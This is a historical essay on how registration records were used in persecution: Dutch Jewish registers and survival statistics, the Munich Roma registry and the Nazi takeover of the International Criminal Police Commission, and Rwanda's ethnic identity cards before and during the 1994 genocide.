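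The evidence did not support several popular explanations. Neither a pro-German mayor nor the local vote for the Dutch Nazi party made a significant difference. Jews also survived more often in towns that were more deferential to authority, although Blom and Moore had suggested that Dutch deference made the persecution easier. Croes and Tammes, who reported this finding, measured deference by how closely the vote for religious parties matched the number of believers.

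The results for the seven German police districts are harder to interpret. Survival was lower under the most violent bureau, in Groningen, than under the moderately violent ones, but not significantly lower than under the least violent. With so few districts, one unusual bureau could produce this pattern.

Croes suspects that the hunt for people in hiding explains much of the Dutch death rate. He estimates that at least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands and that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium about 30,000 hid, and the Germans caught at most 8,240. The capture rate was about 43 percent in the Netherlands and 27 percent in Belgium.

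That large difference accounts for few of the extra deaths. At the Belgian capture rate, about 4,300 more of the Jews in hiding in the Netherlands would have escaped arrest, which is less than a tenth of the 46,000 extra deaths. Croes thinks several thousand more people may have hidden and been caught, which would raise the number, but it would still be a small part of the total. The larger difference is that about 45 percent of Belgium's Jews went into hiding, while only about 20 percent of those in the Netherlands did. Most of the gap therefore arose among people who never hid, whom the police could most easily reach through an address file.

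### The inference from uniform registration

Every Dutch municipality registered its Jews under the same rules, so Croes is right to infer that registration cannot explain why survival varied so much from town to town. He is also right to conclude that registering did not mean certain death, since more than half the registered Jews in some towns survived.

At the end of his article, Croes goes further and argues that the almost complete registration of the Jews cannot explain the country's low overall survival rate, because local rates varied so widely. This does not follow, since a factor that is the same everywhere can lower survival everywhere.

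In a simplified model, a town's survival rate is S = b + rR + L, where b is a baseline, R is 1 if the town registered its Jews and 0 if it did not, r is the effect of registration, and L covers local conditions such as the police. Since R was 1 in every Dutch town, researchers can estimate only the sum of b and r from the data. The observed survival rates were 20.0 percent in Drenthe and 55.8 percent in Zeeland. These rates are consistent with registration having had no effect, but also with it having cut survival by 20 percentage points everywhere, in which case the rates without it would have been 40.0 and 75.8 percent.

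Tammes also infers too much in his 2009 article. He treats the variation between Dutch towns as strong evidence that registration was not even useful to the persecutors. He also compared 21 countries and areas under German occupation or allied with Germany and found no significant link between registration and the death rate. That comparison at least includes places without registration, but they differed from the Netherlands in many other ways.

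The effect of the records may also have depended on who used them. An up-to-date address file is more dangerous in a town whose police are eager to make arrests, and Tammes makes this point about Amsterdam. If so, the statistical effect of pro-German police includes some of the harm done by the register, and the analysis cannot separate the two.

Blom reviewed the dissertation in 2005, and Croes answered him in *De zesde fase?* on points of fact and on whether historians can avoid quantitative methods. Croes has a good case for counting, since the survival figures ruled out several explanations based on general impressions. But every town in his data had registration, so he cannot estimate its effect from these data.

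### Refugees and the Amsterdam list

A more direct test would compare Jews who registered with Jews who did not. Seltzer and Anderson claim to have found such a contrast, arguing that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands survived more often than Dutch Jews because the refugees avoided registration.

Croes's findings count against this. As far as anyone knows, hardly any Jews refused to register, and in the national analysis German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. Jews of other foreign nationalities survived more often, but there were only about 7,300 of them.

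In Amsterdam, refugees did have an advantage. Tammes (2017), in *Surviving the Holocaust*, traced people on a recovered list of the city's registered Jews, which has 77,238 entries from about May 1941. Between 74.3 and 75.3 percent of them died as a result of the persecution, depending on how one treats natural deaths. He estimated each personal trait's effect on the chance of survival, holding the others constant. The chance was 24.4 percent for his reference group (young, married, Dutch-born women without a job, and unmarried girls). Birth abroad raised it to 33.8 percent, and German rather than Dutch nationality raised it to 27.6 percent.

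Everyone on the list had registered, so avoiding registration cannot explain the refugees' advantage in this study. Tammes suggests that they understood the Nazis' intentions better and were quicker to hide or flee. German Jews also held influential posts on the Jewish Council and in Westerbork, which helped them postpone their own and their relatives' deportation. The advantage was not universal, as Tammes cites a study of Limburg in which German Jews had the lowest survival rate of any nationality.

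Seltzer and Anderson could still be right about a small number of refugees who never registered, because those refugees would not appear on the Amsterdam list or in the national study. But unregistered refugees would have to be far more numerous than historians believe to explain the survival of refugees as a group.

In Amsterdam, the chance of survival also varied widely among people with the same kind of record. It was an estimated 63 percent for Jews married to non-Jews, whom the Germans officially exempted from deportation, and 49 percent for those who had left Judaism without converting. It was 37 percent for senior managers and professionals but only 13 percent for unskilled workers. Money and non-Jewish friends could evidently help people escape even when the police had their address.

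Children under fifteen did not need an identity card, so Tammes expected them to find it easier to hide. Yet those aged six to fourteen had a 19.6 percent chance of survival, lower than that of people aged fifteen to thirty. This is weak evidence that the card did little harm, because children differed from young adults in other important ways. For example, many families did not want to separate in order to hide, and a child could not easily hide alone.

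### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test of the registers' effect would first have to specify which record to imagine missing. If the registration of 1941 had not taken place, the Germans would still have had the municipal cards, which showed who belonged to a Jewish congregation. They could have ordered people to register without those cards, but clerks would have struggled to check the answers and keep addresses current. The identity card and its central duplicate mainly affected people who had already left home.

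The test would also need places or people whose records differed for reasons unrelated to the local police, the strength of the resistance or the wealth of the Jewish community. A town that lost its register to an accidental fire before the deportations would be ideal, if the clerks had not rebuilt it in time. The resistance attack on the Amsterdam register in March 1943 might provide a smaller test. If historians could work out whose cards burned, they could compare those people with others still in the city whose cards survived.

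To study Jews who avoided registration, researchers would need a list of names from another source, such as the membership rolls of pre-war congregations. Even then, differences in money and contacts could distort a comparison with those who registered.

Knowing how the police found each victim would also help. Tammes proposes adding information from the Jewish Council's index cards, including exemptions and the dates people arrived at and left Westerbork. If arrest reports could be linked to the same people, researchers could count how many the police took from their registered address, how many they found through an informer, and how many they caught with false papers. Those counts would show how often the police relied on each record, but not how many of those people they would have found without it.

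## Police files inherited by Nazi Germany: the Munich Roma registry and the International Criminal Police Commission

The Nazis acquired Germany's police files by taking office, whereas they had to invade the Netherlands to get its registers. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his government inherited the police of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded after the First World War. The police files included a registry of Roma and Sinti that officers in Munich had kept since 1899. The annexation of Austria in March 1938 also gave the Nazis control of the International Criminal Police Commission, Interpol's forerunner, which had its headquarters and files in Vienna.

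Sinti are Roma whose families have lived in German-speaking countries for generations. The police called all Roma *Zigeuner* ("Gypsies"), a word now widely considered a slur, and often used it for non-Roma families who lived on the road.

### The Munich registry before 1933

Bavaria already restricted travelling families in 1899, and the Munich police set up an information service to enforce the rules more efficiently. According to *« Harmful tramps » Police professionalization and gypsies in Germany, 1700-1945* (Lucassen, 1997), local officers had to report to it, preferably by telephone or telegraph. They gave the travellers' personal details and identity papers, the number of caravans and horses, the direction of travel, any offences and what the police had done about them. Officers who had taken no action had to explain why. The service's head, Alfred Dillmann, also obtained copies of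 birth, marriage and death records, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Bavarian Precedent*.

In 1905 Dillmann published 7,000 copies of the *Zigeunerbuch* ("Gypsy book") for official use. It listed 3,350 names and described 613 people in detail. According to the Documentation and Cultural Centre of German Sinti and Roma, the annex had photographs of another 32 people.

Dillmann counted anyone who travelled with their family as a Gypsy, whatever their ancestry or nationality, but he divided the 613 people into 440 "Gypsies" and 173 who lived like them. Lucassen found that skin colour and language had little to do with this division. Dillmann was more likely to call someone a real Gypsy if the police doubted their name or place of birth. Most of the offences were minor, such as vagrancy, and resulted from life on the road or from the rules against it.

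The sensitive field in these files recorded a police officer's judgement of how a family lived, so a pedlar with no Roma ancestors could appear in Dillmann's book and a Sinti family with a permanent home could be missing from it.

In 1911 the Bavarian police began fingerprinting all Roma in the state, and that December Bavaria invited other German states to Munich to discuss a common policy. Prussia objected to the cost of extending the registry, and several states feared that Dillmann's broad definition would hurt respectable traders. The delegates eventually agreed on a definition that covered both people who were Gypsies by race and people who travelled like them. The registry grew to include people from other states, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Persecution of Roma (Gypsies) in Prewar Germany, 1933–1939*, but it remained a Bavarian office that depended on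 its neighbours' cooperation.

Although the Weimar constitution gave Roma full and equal citizenship, the Bavarian parliament passed a law against "Gypsies, travellers and the work-shy" in July 1926. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Sinti & Roma* describes the law as requiring their systematic registration. Families needed police permission to travel with caravans, and the police could send anyone over sixteen without regular employment to a workhouse for up to two years. Lucassen notes that the law was the first to define Gypsies in racial terms. The interior ministry claimed in its proposal that their descendants kept the same traits despite generations of intermarriage.

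Local officials often undermined the law by continuing to issue trading permits to the families it targeted, and the Munich police complained that these officials were too lenient. This leniency gave travelling families some protection, but a new government could end it without changing the law.

### Lawful succession and the move to Berlin

The Nazi government inherited both the Munich files and laws that allowed the police to detain many of the people listed in the files. After 1933 the police enforced these laws more rigorously.

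*The Logic of Nazification* (Deflem 2002) describes how the regime removed unwanted police officers, tied police agencies to Nazi organisations such as the SS, and centralised the separate state forces. Heinrich Himmler, who already led the SS, became chief of all German police in June 1936. Prussia's reluctance to pay could no longer keep the registry regional.

In October 1938 Himmler moved the Munich office, with its staff and files, into the Reich Criminal Police Office in Berlin (Lernen aus der Geschichte), where it became the Reich Central Office for Combating the Gypsy Nuisance. Georg Geyer, a Bavarian police official quoted by Rose (2019) in *Sinti, Roma und die Polizei*, recalled that Bavaria had to hand over about 16,000 family files.

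The regime wanted to classify Roma by descent, but Dillmann's categories were poorly suited to this, just as Dutch congregation membership was poorly suited to classifying Jews. Robert Ritter, a racial scientist who ran a research institute in the Reich Health Office from 1936, took on the work. Kurda (2024), in *The Evolution of International Policing against “Gypsies” in Central Europe*, explains that Ritter's team worked with the police to collect body measurements, fingerprints, photographs and blood samples, and arranged the results in genealogical tables. From August 1941 the police used Ritter's letter codes, which ran from Z for a "pure Gypsy" through three grades of mixed descent to NZ for a non-Gypsy.

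Ritter's institute had written about 24,000 assessments by the end of 1944. It sent them to regional police offices, which added them to their files. In May 1940 the police deported whole families to occupied Poland, and in December 1942 Himmler ordered that people of mixed descent and several other groups of Roma be deported to Auschwitz. Kurda finds that the assessments helped the police identify assimilated people whom they could not otherwise have told apart from the general population.

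The contribution of the older Munich files is less certain. Lucassen argues that persecution in the twentieth century was based on genealogies German police had gathered since the 1840s, when a Hanover police journal began printing the family trees of travelling families. Geyer's figures partly support this. His post-war office had about 10,000 family files covering 20,000 to 25,000 people. At the same ratio, the 16,000 files sent to Berlin would have covered 32,000 to 40,000 people. The entire national police registry had about 30,000 files in 1942.

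The comparison is rough, because the Munich files also included travellers who were not Roma and probably people who had died. But it suggests that the police in Berlin began with the names of a large share of the people they were looking for.

Those people might have been caught even without the files. A decree of December 1938 set up a new national registration of Roma, and the police had four years to complete it before the order to deport Roma to Auschwitz. The old records probably saved the police time and revealed family connections that people might have concealed from Ritter's staff. As in the Netherlands, the persecutors combined an existing record with a new registration, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

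### The Bavarian files after 1945

At the end of 1945 the Munich police still had a department for "Gypsy issues", with some of its wartime staff. One of them was Josef Zeiser. He and his superior, August Wutz, had accompanied the train that took Munich's Sinti families to Auschwitz in March 1943. A denazification court sentenced both men to ten years in a labour camp in 1947, but an appeals chamber ordered their release the following July, according to the Documentation and Cultural Centre of German Sinti and Roma.

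The American occupation authorities annulled the 1926 law in July 1947, but the Bavarian police set up a new central office, now for *Landfahrer* (travellers). Geyer, who had joined the SS in 1940, was running it by 1952. In 1956 he wrote that the obvious course had been to build the new office on the surviving records.

When camp survivors applied for compensation, these records harmed them again. Police officials gave evidence about them from the Nazi files and described the deportation of whole families as crime prevention, according to *The perpetrators’ defining powers* by the Documentation and Cultural Centre of German Sinti and Roma. Geyer himself testified as an accredited expert.

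The registry thus began under the Bavarian monarchy and continued in some form under the Weimar Republic, the Nazi dictatorship and the Federal Republic. Individual papers are harder to trace through all four regimes because so many went to Berlin in 1938, but some clearly survived the Nazi state. The catalogue entry for a Munich police file titled *Zigeuner*, held by the Stadtarchiv München, lists material from 1943 and from 1953 to 1957, including the names of Sinti and Roma arrested in 1943. In Hamburg, Rose reports, the criminal police took over the Nazi-era card index in 1948 and had opened another 1,120 files by 1971.

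Bavaria closed its traveller office in 1965. The state interior ministry later said the office's files had been destroyed in the early 1970s, according to the Stiftung Bayerische Gedenkstätten's *Looking back. Looking ahead. 2020-2025*, but the Nazi racial reports are still missing.

Registration continued in other forms. In 1982 Germany's interior ministers decided to keep the code ZN, for "Gypsy name", in police records. About 130 Sinti and Roma, including survivors of the genocide, demonstrated outside the federal criminal police headquarters the following January. Officials promised to drop the code. According to Rose, who chairs the Central Council of German Sinti and Roma, they kept the data and renamed the category, first to "frequently changing place of residence" and then to "mobile ethnic minority". In the early 1990s Bavaria set up another database of travellers, which the police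 ran until 1999 even though the data protection commissioner had called it impermissible. A federal police unit collected data on Sinti and Roma until 2001.

### An international archive in Vienna

The Munich registry also served as a model for an international one. Police officials from several countries had founded the International Criminal Police Commission in Vienna in 1923 to pursue criminals across borders. Deflem (2000), in *Bureaucratization and Social Control*, finds such cooperation puzzling at first sight, because police forces are central institutions of states that guard their sovereignty. The Commission avoided the problem by leaving each member in charge of its own police, while headquarters passed on information and wanted notices. Austria provided money, offices and staff, and the Vienna police's files formed the core of the international records. By 1940 the Commission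 represented more than forty states.

The Commission's central archive was small, with fewer than 4,000 case files before the war. But in 1931 the Swiss police chief, Heinrich Rothmund, proposed that the Commission set up an international office for Roma, citing Munich's central office and Dillmann's book as successes. In 1934 the Czechoslovak delegate, Josef Vaňasek, recommended collecting fingerprints and drawing up family trees. The office opened in Vienna in March 1936 to store names, photographs, fingerprints, criminal records and genealogies.

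Kurda sees the genealogies as a sign of Nazi influence because the delegates approved them at a 1935 meeting where German officials promoted their racial theories. Yet Vaňasek had made his recommendation before Nazi police attended any of the Commission's meetings. Switzerland, Austria and Czechoslovakia did most to create the registry, while Austria was still independent.

### How Germany gained control

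In 1934 the Commission's members accepted an Italian proposal to attach the presidency permanently to the Vienna police. At their London meeting in 1937 they confirmed that the head of the Vienna police would hold it until 1942. Whoever appointed Vienna's police chief therefore also chose the Commission's president. Deflem found no direct evidence that Germany had arranged the London decision, although an Italian delegate had again made the proposal and Italy was by then Germany's ally.

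On 12 March 1938, the day German troops entered Austria, the Commission's president, Michael Skubl, learned that Himmler was demanding his resignation. The Nazis imprisoned him until the end of the war. In April the new police chief, the Austrian Nazi Otto Steinhäusl, became president under the Commission's existing rules.

Steinhäusl died in June 1940, and the Commission's secretary general, Oskar Dressler, asked members to accept Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the German Security Police, as president. Twenty-seven officials from fifteen states agreed, well short of the required two-thirds majority. The leadership got around the requirement by leaving out countries it could not contact and treating abstentions as a lack of opposition. In August Heydrich announced that the vote had been unanimous and that the headquarters would move to Berlin. The Commission became part of the Reich Criminal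 Police Office, which had already absorbed the Munich registry.

### Why members kept cooperating

The American case is the best documented, because Deflem used 1,758 pages of FBI records. The FBI saw membership in the Commission as a technical matter of catching fugitives and decided to join after the London meeting of 1937. Approval took so long that President Roosevelt signed the necessary law only in June 1938, three months after Germany annexed Austria.

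The Commission still looked much the same to officials in Washington. Dressler, who had been secretary general since 1923, continued to write cordial letters about ordinary police business. When the State Department asked in March 1939 whether Germany had taken over, the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, first replied that the Commission was independent, though he soon acknowledged its "distinctly Austro-German atmosphere". He refused the Commission's requests for passport records. On 4 December 1941, after a letter arrived from a Berlin address, he ordered his staff to stop writing to the Commission.

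Other members' motives are less clear, and so is how much they cooperated. In 1943 Dressler claimed that twenty-one countries, including Britain and the United States, were still working with Berlin. The FBI had stopped two years earlier, though the United States never formally withdrew and the Commission kept sending it wanted notices. Deflem concludes that the Nazis mostly maintained an appearance of continuity. A German memorandum of May 1944 suggested that enemy countries' participation might help Germany obtain better peace terms.

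### Documented and suspected uses

Several documents show that the Nazis wanted to use the Commission for their own purposes. In March 1939 Karl Zindel, a German police official, asked members to send data to the Roma office and to set up national registries, but several countries replied that the question did not concern them. After the move to Berlin, officials added an entry for race to the Commission's search forms, next to religion. In December 1941 Himmler told the German police to help turn the Commission into a global police headquarters. The Commission also continued to publish wanted notices, including one in 1944 for a suspected fraudster in Prague who was presumed to be Roma.

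None of this shows that anyone used a Commission file to find a person for deportation. The Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal alleged in 1975 that the Nazis had used the Commission to track down criminals and force them to inform on Jews. He later added that the Nazis had used its files to find forgers, whom they forced to produce foreign banknotes in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. The historian Thomas Huonker infers from the Commission's close ties with the Reich Main Security Office, the combined SS and police headquarters, that the Commission played a decisive part in the genocide of Jews and Roma.

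Deflem thinks it improbable that the Germans used the files effectively. The collection grew to about 18,000 files by the end of the war, but the Germans had far larger collections in the national police systems of the countries they occupied. Kurda finds no conclusive evidence that the Commission was involved in the genocide of the Roma, yet concludes that it prepared the ground for it. The ideas and working relationships the Commission encouraged may have done so, but it remains unproven that its records did.

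Some of the stronger claims come from a campaign against Interpol in the 1970s. According to *Humanity and “Red Tape”* (Scipioni, 2015), a body funded by the Church of Scientology led the campaign. Heydrich planned to hold the Wannsee Conference at the Commission's headquarters in December 1941, but he postponed it and used a different villa the following month. One popular story wrongly places the conference at the headquarters.

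Accounts of what happened to the archive differ. American troops reported finding the records of 18,000 criminals in Berlin in August 1945. The following year the Belgian police official Florent Louwage had about 4,000 files in Brussels. According to other accounts, the records were destroyed or taken to Moscow. Because it is unclear which files survived, the lack of proof that the Nazis used the archive for persecution does not rule out that they did.

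### Control through the host country

The Commission matters here because of how Germany gained control of it, even if its files did little harm. More than forty states eventually belonged to it, but Germany needed to take over only one of them to get the Commission's president, staff and archive. A member that objected could stop sending information, as the FBI did, but stopping did not recover what it had already sent. Deflem argues that the Commission's independence from politics made it easier to take over, because its founders had designed a technical service that any police force could run.

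The Commission's limited central archive was probably its members' best protection. Each country kept most of its records at home, so Germany gained far less by taking over the Commission than by occupying the countries.

When police officials from seventeen countries revived the Commission in Brussels in 1946, they moved its headquarters to Paris and appointed an executive committee from five countries. Its 1956 constitution, which renamed it Interpol, banned activities of a political, military, religious or racial character. These changes made it harder for one government to claim the leadership by right, but the headquarters still had to be in one country.

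## Ethnic identity papers in Rwanda, from 1930 to the genocide of 1994

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians in Rwanda murdered at least half a million of the country's Tutsi minority. They killed many of the victims at roadblocks after reading "Tutsi" on their identity cards. A common account holds Belgium, which ruled Rwanda from the First World War until 1962, responsible for the cards. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, wrote that the colonial government of the 1930s had not meant to assist a genocide, but that its decision to put group identity on ID cards "had that result all the same".

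Belgian officials introduced the ethnicity entry on identity papers, but the government of independent Rwanda kept it for three decades, copied it into other records and based its policies on it. The common account leaves out the government's role.

### Booklets under Belgian rule

Rwanda's Hutu majority and its Tutsi and Twa minorities spoke the same language, practised the same religion and lived on the same hills, as the journalist Richard Dowden notes in *Death and Identity in Rwanda*. Tutsi mostly herded cattle, Hutu mostly farmed, and the few Twa hunted or made pots. People inherited these labels from their fathers, but the labels also reflected wealth and power. The same person could be Hutu in one context and Tutsi in another, according to Vervust's study of the colonial archives, *The Relative Importance of Ethnicity, Class and Race in Colonial Rwanda*. European officials saw the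 groups as races and the Tutsi as natural rulers, although in the 1950s rural Tutsi were on average no richer than rural Hutu.

According to the historian Florent Piton's *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace* (2019), the Belgian administration considered making its subjects wear metal identification bracelets linked to a huge fingerprint register in the mid-1920s. It soon chose identity booklets instead, like those in the Belgian Congo. The historian Léon Saur's *Rwanda: Identity Papers under Belgian Colonial Occupation* dates their mass distribution to the second half of 1930, during the first general census of able-bodied men. The booklets had 16 to 24 pages and worked as a portable personal file. They seem to have served mainly to identify the holder and show whether he had paid his taxes. Identity cards did not appear until after independence.

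The word "Hutu", "Tutsi" or "Twa" appeared on the fourth page of the identity document. The 1944 model that Vervust describes also had space for a fingerprint, the holder's height, a medical record, cattle taxes, residence permits and a firearms licence. It gave the holder's clan separately, under the Kinyarwanda word *ubwoko*.

The records Vervust examined do not support the popular story that Belgian officials classed anyone with ten cows as Tutsi. Surveys from the late 1920s list Tutsi with three or five cattle, and Hutu with ten, eighteen and even forty. The surveys are older than the identity booklets, but she found no sign of such a rule in the records of later censuses either. The number ten came from tax regulations, which used it in some districts to decide which Tutsi had to pay.

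Officials usually wrote down whatever ethnic category the holder gave. Because most chiefs were Tutsi, the Tutsi label brought prestige, and in 1953 an administrator reported that many newly rich Hutu had declared themselves Tutsi. Local elites could also take the label away. In Nyanza in 1936, Tutsi nobles had several families of "dubious origins" moved to the Hutu category. People could still change category, but the booklets made it harder to belong to both at once.

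Rwandan leaders tried to abolish the ethnic entry on identity papers before independence. In June 1956 the high council asked for the three ethnic labels to be removed from official documents. The senior Belgian official in Rwanda supported the request, but his superiors did not act on it, and a second attempt in 1958 also failed. By then, an emerging Hutu movement wanted to keep the entry. In the Bahutu Manifesto of March 1957, nine Hutu intellectuals argued that without it nobody could prove statistically that Tutsi monopolised power. A government cannot measure discrimination against a group it does not record, but the same entry could also help a later government to discriminate.

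In November 1959, during the revolution that ended Tutsi rule, Hutu crowds began burning Tutsi homes, and they sometimes consulted official papers. A missionary saw two armed men question a Hutu who insisted that a nearby house belonged to another Hutu. The armed men demanded to see the owner's tax booklet, which marked him as Tutsi. But both "Tutsi" and "Hutu" had several lines through them, so the missionary's party argued that the entry was unclear, and the men left the house standing.

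### Cards, registers and quotas after independence

The Hutu politicians who governed Rwanda from 1962 inherited the colonial papers and made them more systematic. A 1964 law required people to have identity cards. The 1981 law that replaced it, still in force in 1994, required everyone over sixteen to carry one. The holder's category ("Hutu", "Tutsi", "Twa" or "naturalised") appeared beneath the photograph on an inside page.

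Rwandans got their cards from the commune, the unit of local government, run by a mayor (*bourgmestre*). For each cardholder, the commune also kept a census sheet with the person's ethnicity, work, family and changes of residence. It had separate registers of population, births, marriages and deaths. A family that moved to another commune had to notify both mayors and exchange its old cards for new ones, and even a stay of more than three days required a residence permit.

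The colonial government had introduced the ethnic label, but Piton traced its entry into birth registers to the years after independence. In the commune of Karago, the birth register for 1972–73 still gave each child's clan under *ubwoko*. In the register for 1976–78, a clerk had crossed out the printed French heading "family", written "ethnicity" in pen, and filled the column with Hutu, Tutsi and Twa. By the 1980s, printed birth registers had three ethnic columns, for the child, the father and the mother.

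The registers also provided figures for the central government. From the late 1970s, mayors' monthly population reports gave figures by ethnicity. The government used such statistics for a policy called *iringaniza*, or balance, which limited each group's share of secondary-school places, public jobs and some private jobs to its supposed share of the population. Each pupil's school record stated their ethnicity, and survivors remember teachers telling the Tutsi children in a class to stand up. In 1986 the education ministry complained that Tutsi still exceeded their quota in almost every year, and proposed reducing their admissions over five or ten years to compensate.

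### The search for "false Hutu"

The quotas gave Tutsi a strong reason to obtain Hutu papers. In 1978 the education minister warned school heads that some pupils were Tutsi one year and Hutu the next. He said people often tore up the census sheet in the commune's files and replaced it with a more convenient one. When the official Tutsi share of the population fell from 11.05 percent in 1979 to 10.94 percent in 1980, the interior ministry blamed falsified papers and marriages between Hutu men and Tutsi women, whose children counted as Hutu. Fraud did occur, but its extent is unknown, and the authorities themselves seem to have manipulated the statistics to keep the Tutsi quota low.

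The government responded by investigating people's ancestry. Piton cites a case from the political scientist Jean-Paul Kimonyo about a director in the industry ministry. Investigators found that officials had registered his family as Hutu around 1950 because it owned no cattle, although its ancestors were Tutsi. In December 1985 the interior minister decided not to change the director's status. But in February 1987, apparently at the request of the president's office, the interior ministry ordered the local prefect to confiscate the papers of all descendants of the director's grandfather and issue new ones marked "Tutsi".

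An interior ministry memo of December 1989 tried to set general rules for people who had changed ethnicity on their papers. Tutsi who had become Hutu on paper around 1950 because they were poor could remain Hutu, while those who had changed their papers after the revolution of 1959 had to change them back. Hutu who had taken Tutsi identity booklets around 1950 for the advantages had to stay Tutsi, so their descendants could be kept in a persecuted group.

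By this time local officials were also reporting ordinary citizens. In 1987 an intelligence office in Kibungo investigated three men, including one whose widowed father could not recite his family tree. The office could not settle the case because the man's neighbours were all newcomers who did not know his relatives. These inquiries established the principle that the bearer's ancestry determined whether a Hutu card was false, even when a mayor had signed it.

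### The reform announced in 1990

On 1 October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army formed mainly by Tutsi refugees in Uganda, invaded Rwanda. The war made it more dangerous to carry a card marked "Tutsi", and some officials became stricter about the ethnicity entered on cards. Jovithe Ryaka, a Tutsi from the commune of Kabarondo, described an example to a Paris court in 2018, at the appeal of two former mayors convicted over the genocide. Ryaka had lost his papers, and a clerk he played football with made him a new card that said "Hutu", telling him it would be useful one day. The mayor, Octavien Ngenzi, refused to sign it. He fined the clerk 500 francs and made out another card that said "Tutsi".

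President Juvénal Habyarimana, who had taken power in a coup in 1973, at first dismissed calls to remove the ethnicity entry on identity cards, telling reporters in Paris on 18 October 1990 that it was not a priority. On 13 November he announced a new card without it. He presented the change as a wartime security measure, saying that the enemy had exploited weaknesses in the old card and that the new one would be much more secure. In December he told his party's central committee that removing ethnicity would also bring Rwanda into line with international human rights agreements.

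*Kangura*, a newspaper founded that May, led the extremist press in campaigning against the plan. It argued that ethnicity was as natural as sex and that only people with bad intentions would want to hide it. It claimed that most Tutsi had already changed their papers and taken school places and jobs meant for Hutu, and that a card without the ethnic entry would make this deception official. In March 1992 an editorial demanded that the government suspend the reform and restore the Tutsi label to everyone who had dropped it.

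The government never carried out the reform and distributed no new cards before April 1994. It is unclear how much *Kangura*'s campaign contributed to this, as opposed to the war or the president's lack of enthusiasm.

### Papers and lists during the genocide

Habyarimana died on 6 April 1994 when his plane was shot down, and the killing began within hours. Hutu extremists formed an interim government that kept the prefects, mayors and gendarmes at work and used them to organise the massacres.

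From the start, identity cards were used both to identify Tutsi and to confirm the names of particular people on death lists, who included Hutu opponents of the regime. Brent Beardsley, an officer in the United Nations force, described both uses to the international tribunal for Rwanda. He had reached the church at Gikondo, in the capital, Kigali, on the afternoon of the massacre there, and spoke to two military observers and a priest who had seen it. They told him that gendarmes had gone through the area with a list and brought people to the church. The gendarmes took the adults' identity cards and checked them against the list, then militiamen killed the people inside with machetes and clubs. Two Spanish forensic doctors who visited a chapel at the site that autumn found partly burnt documents on the altar, all belonging to Tutsi.

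Elsewhere, soldiers and militiamen checked papers at roadblocks, which were often only a few hundred metres apart. Dowden picked up two cards at one of them in 1994. One belonged to a 20-year-old Hutu man. The other belonged to Gahigi Protais, a 39-year-old Tutsi, and had blood across the photograph.

Senior officials used the radio to tell the men at the roadblocks what to check. On 10 May Kigali's prefect, Tharcisse Renzaho, read out a list that included identity cards, travel passes, residence permits, and written orders for civil servants on official business. Officials in Butare, in the south, said that people fleeing the fighting should wait ten to twenty metres from a roadblock and come forward in groups of five to ten. Speakers on the state station usually talked of catching RPF infiltrators. On RTLM, the extremists' own station, a militia member said more frankly that people needed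 papers proving they descended from "Sebahinzi", the father of the cultivators, which meant Hutu.

Throwing away a Tutsi identity card was not a safe way to escape. A militiaman warned that anyone without papers might be held at a roadblock or die there. A guard at a Kigali roadblock told state radio how his group had dealt with two men who said they had lost their documents. The guards decided that the men were *inyenzi* ("cockroaches", a name for the rebels and for Tutsi generally) because each was wearing four pairs of trousers and could not name his home commune. He said the guards then did their "work", a euphemism for killing.

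Local officials provided much of the administrative knowledge. In 1999 Rwanda's justice ministry published a list of people suspected of organising the killings or taking a leading part in them. The list included 78 of the 139 mayors in office on 6 April 1994. These were accusations, not convictions, but they suggest that in over half the communes the mayor who signed the identity cards may also have helped to direct the murders.

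### What killers did when they distrusted the papers

The government's long campaign against false papers had taught people to doubt the cards. In *Papers to Ward Off the Threat* (2021), Piton calls this "documentary uncertainty". As early as 15 April, officials in the northern prefecture of Ruhengeri decided that checking cards was not enough because the enemy had stolen some. On 20 May, François Karera, the sub-prefect for the countryside around Kigali, announced that cards issued after 6 April were invalid. He said the men at roadblocks should ask anyone who presented one to name their mayor, local councillor and neighbourhood.

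Some of these suspicions led to the deaths of people with valid cards. Some communes near Kigali stamped cards "RP", for *registre de la population*. Renzaho said in May that men at roadblocks had mistaken the letters for RPF and in some cases killed the holders. In June he warned of another supposed trick, saying that RPF spies cut small V-shaped notches into the edges of their cards so their own side would recognise them.

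Killers also judged people by appearance, using the colonial stereotype that Tutsi were tall and thin, with narrow noses and light skin. An RTLM presenter told listeners in June to look at a person's nose and then break it. This method endangered Hutu as well. In another broadcast, a speaker complained that men at roadblocks were rejecting Hutu cards if the holder had a small nose or light skin, and warned that Hutu would end up exterminating one another. The speaker advised anyone in doubt to check with the local councillor or mayor. The authorities evidently considered the communal offices more reliable than identity cards or appearance.

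Neighbours could expose someone whose papers passed inspection, and could investigate the past of a family they had not previously suspected. The political scientist Timothy Longman described such a case in 2001, which Piton retells. Claudette, a young woman with a Hutu card, had attended secondary school and met little discrimination. In April 1994 people in her community began to suspect that her family was not Hutu and sent a delegation to her father's home region to find out. It reported that her grandfather had been known as a Tutsi before he moved away. Killers murdered her grandfather on the hill where he lived, and neighbours caught and killed her father after he had fled. A soldier kept her younger sister alive as his sexual slave. Claudette survived because Catholic nuns hid her in their convent for two months.

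Claudette's grandfather had not thought of his Hutu card as a forgery. Vervust quotes his explanation to her that he was not rich and had no power, so there was no reason to call him Tutsi. He was right in the older sense of the word, but his killers cared only about descent.

### Where the cards decided who died

*Intolerably Inferior Identity* (Nardone, 2010) quotes Jim Fussell, a researcher on genocide and identity documents, who calls the cards a "facilitating factor" in the genocide. Piton claims more strongly in his introduction that Rwanda's methods of identification made it possible to kill so many people in barely three months. His evidence better supports Fussell's cautious wording, since it shows that killers in many situations did without cards or overruled them.

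The card mattered most when the killers did not know the person. One Tutsi woman had managed to get a Hutu card in 1979. In 1994 killers took her to the edge of a mass grave four times, and spared her each time after she showed the card. A hotel worker in Butare survived with a card he had altered himself. Officials had mistakenly put a light line through "Tutsi" as well as "Hutu", so he darkened the line through "Tutsi" until the one through "Hutu" was hard to notice. He said this worked only because he came from another area and nobody in Butare knew him.

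Such testimony comes from people whom a Hutu card protected. Most of those whose false papers failed did not live to describe it, so survivors' accounts probably exaggerate how well the cards protected people. These accounts are still good evidence that some killers relied on the ethnic entry, because the woman's appearance and story were presumably the same with or without the card.

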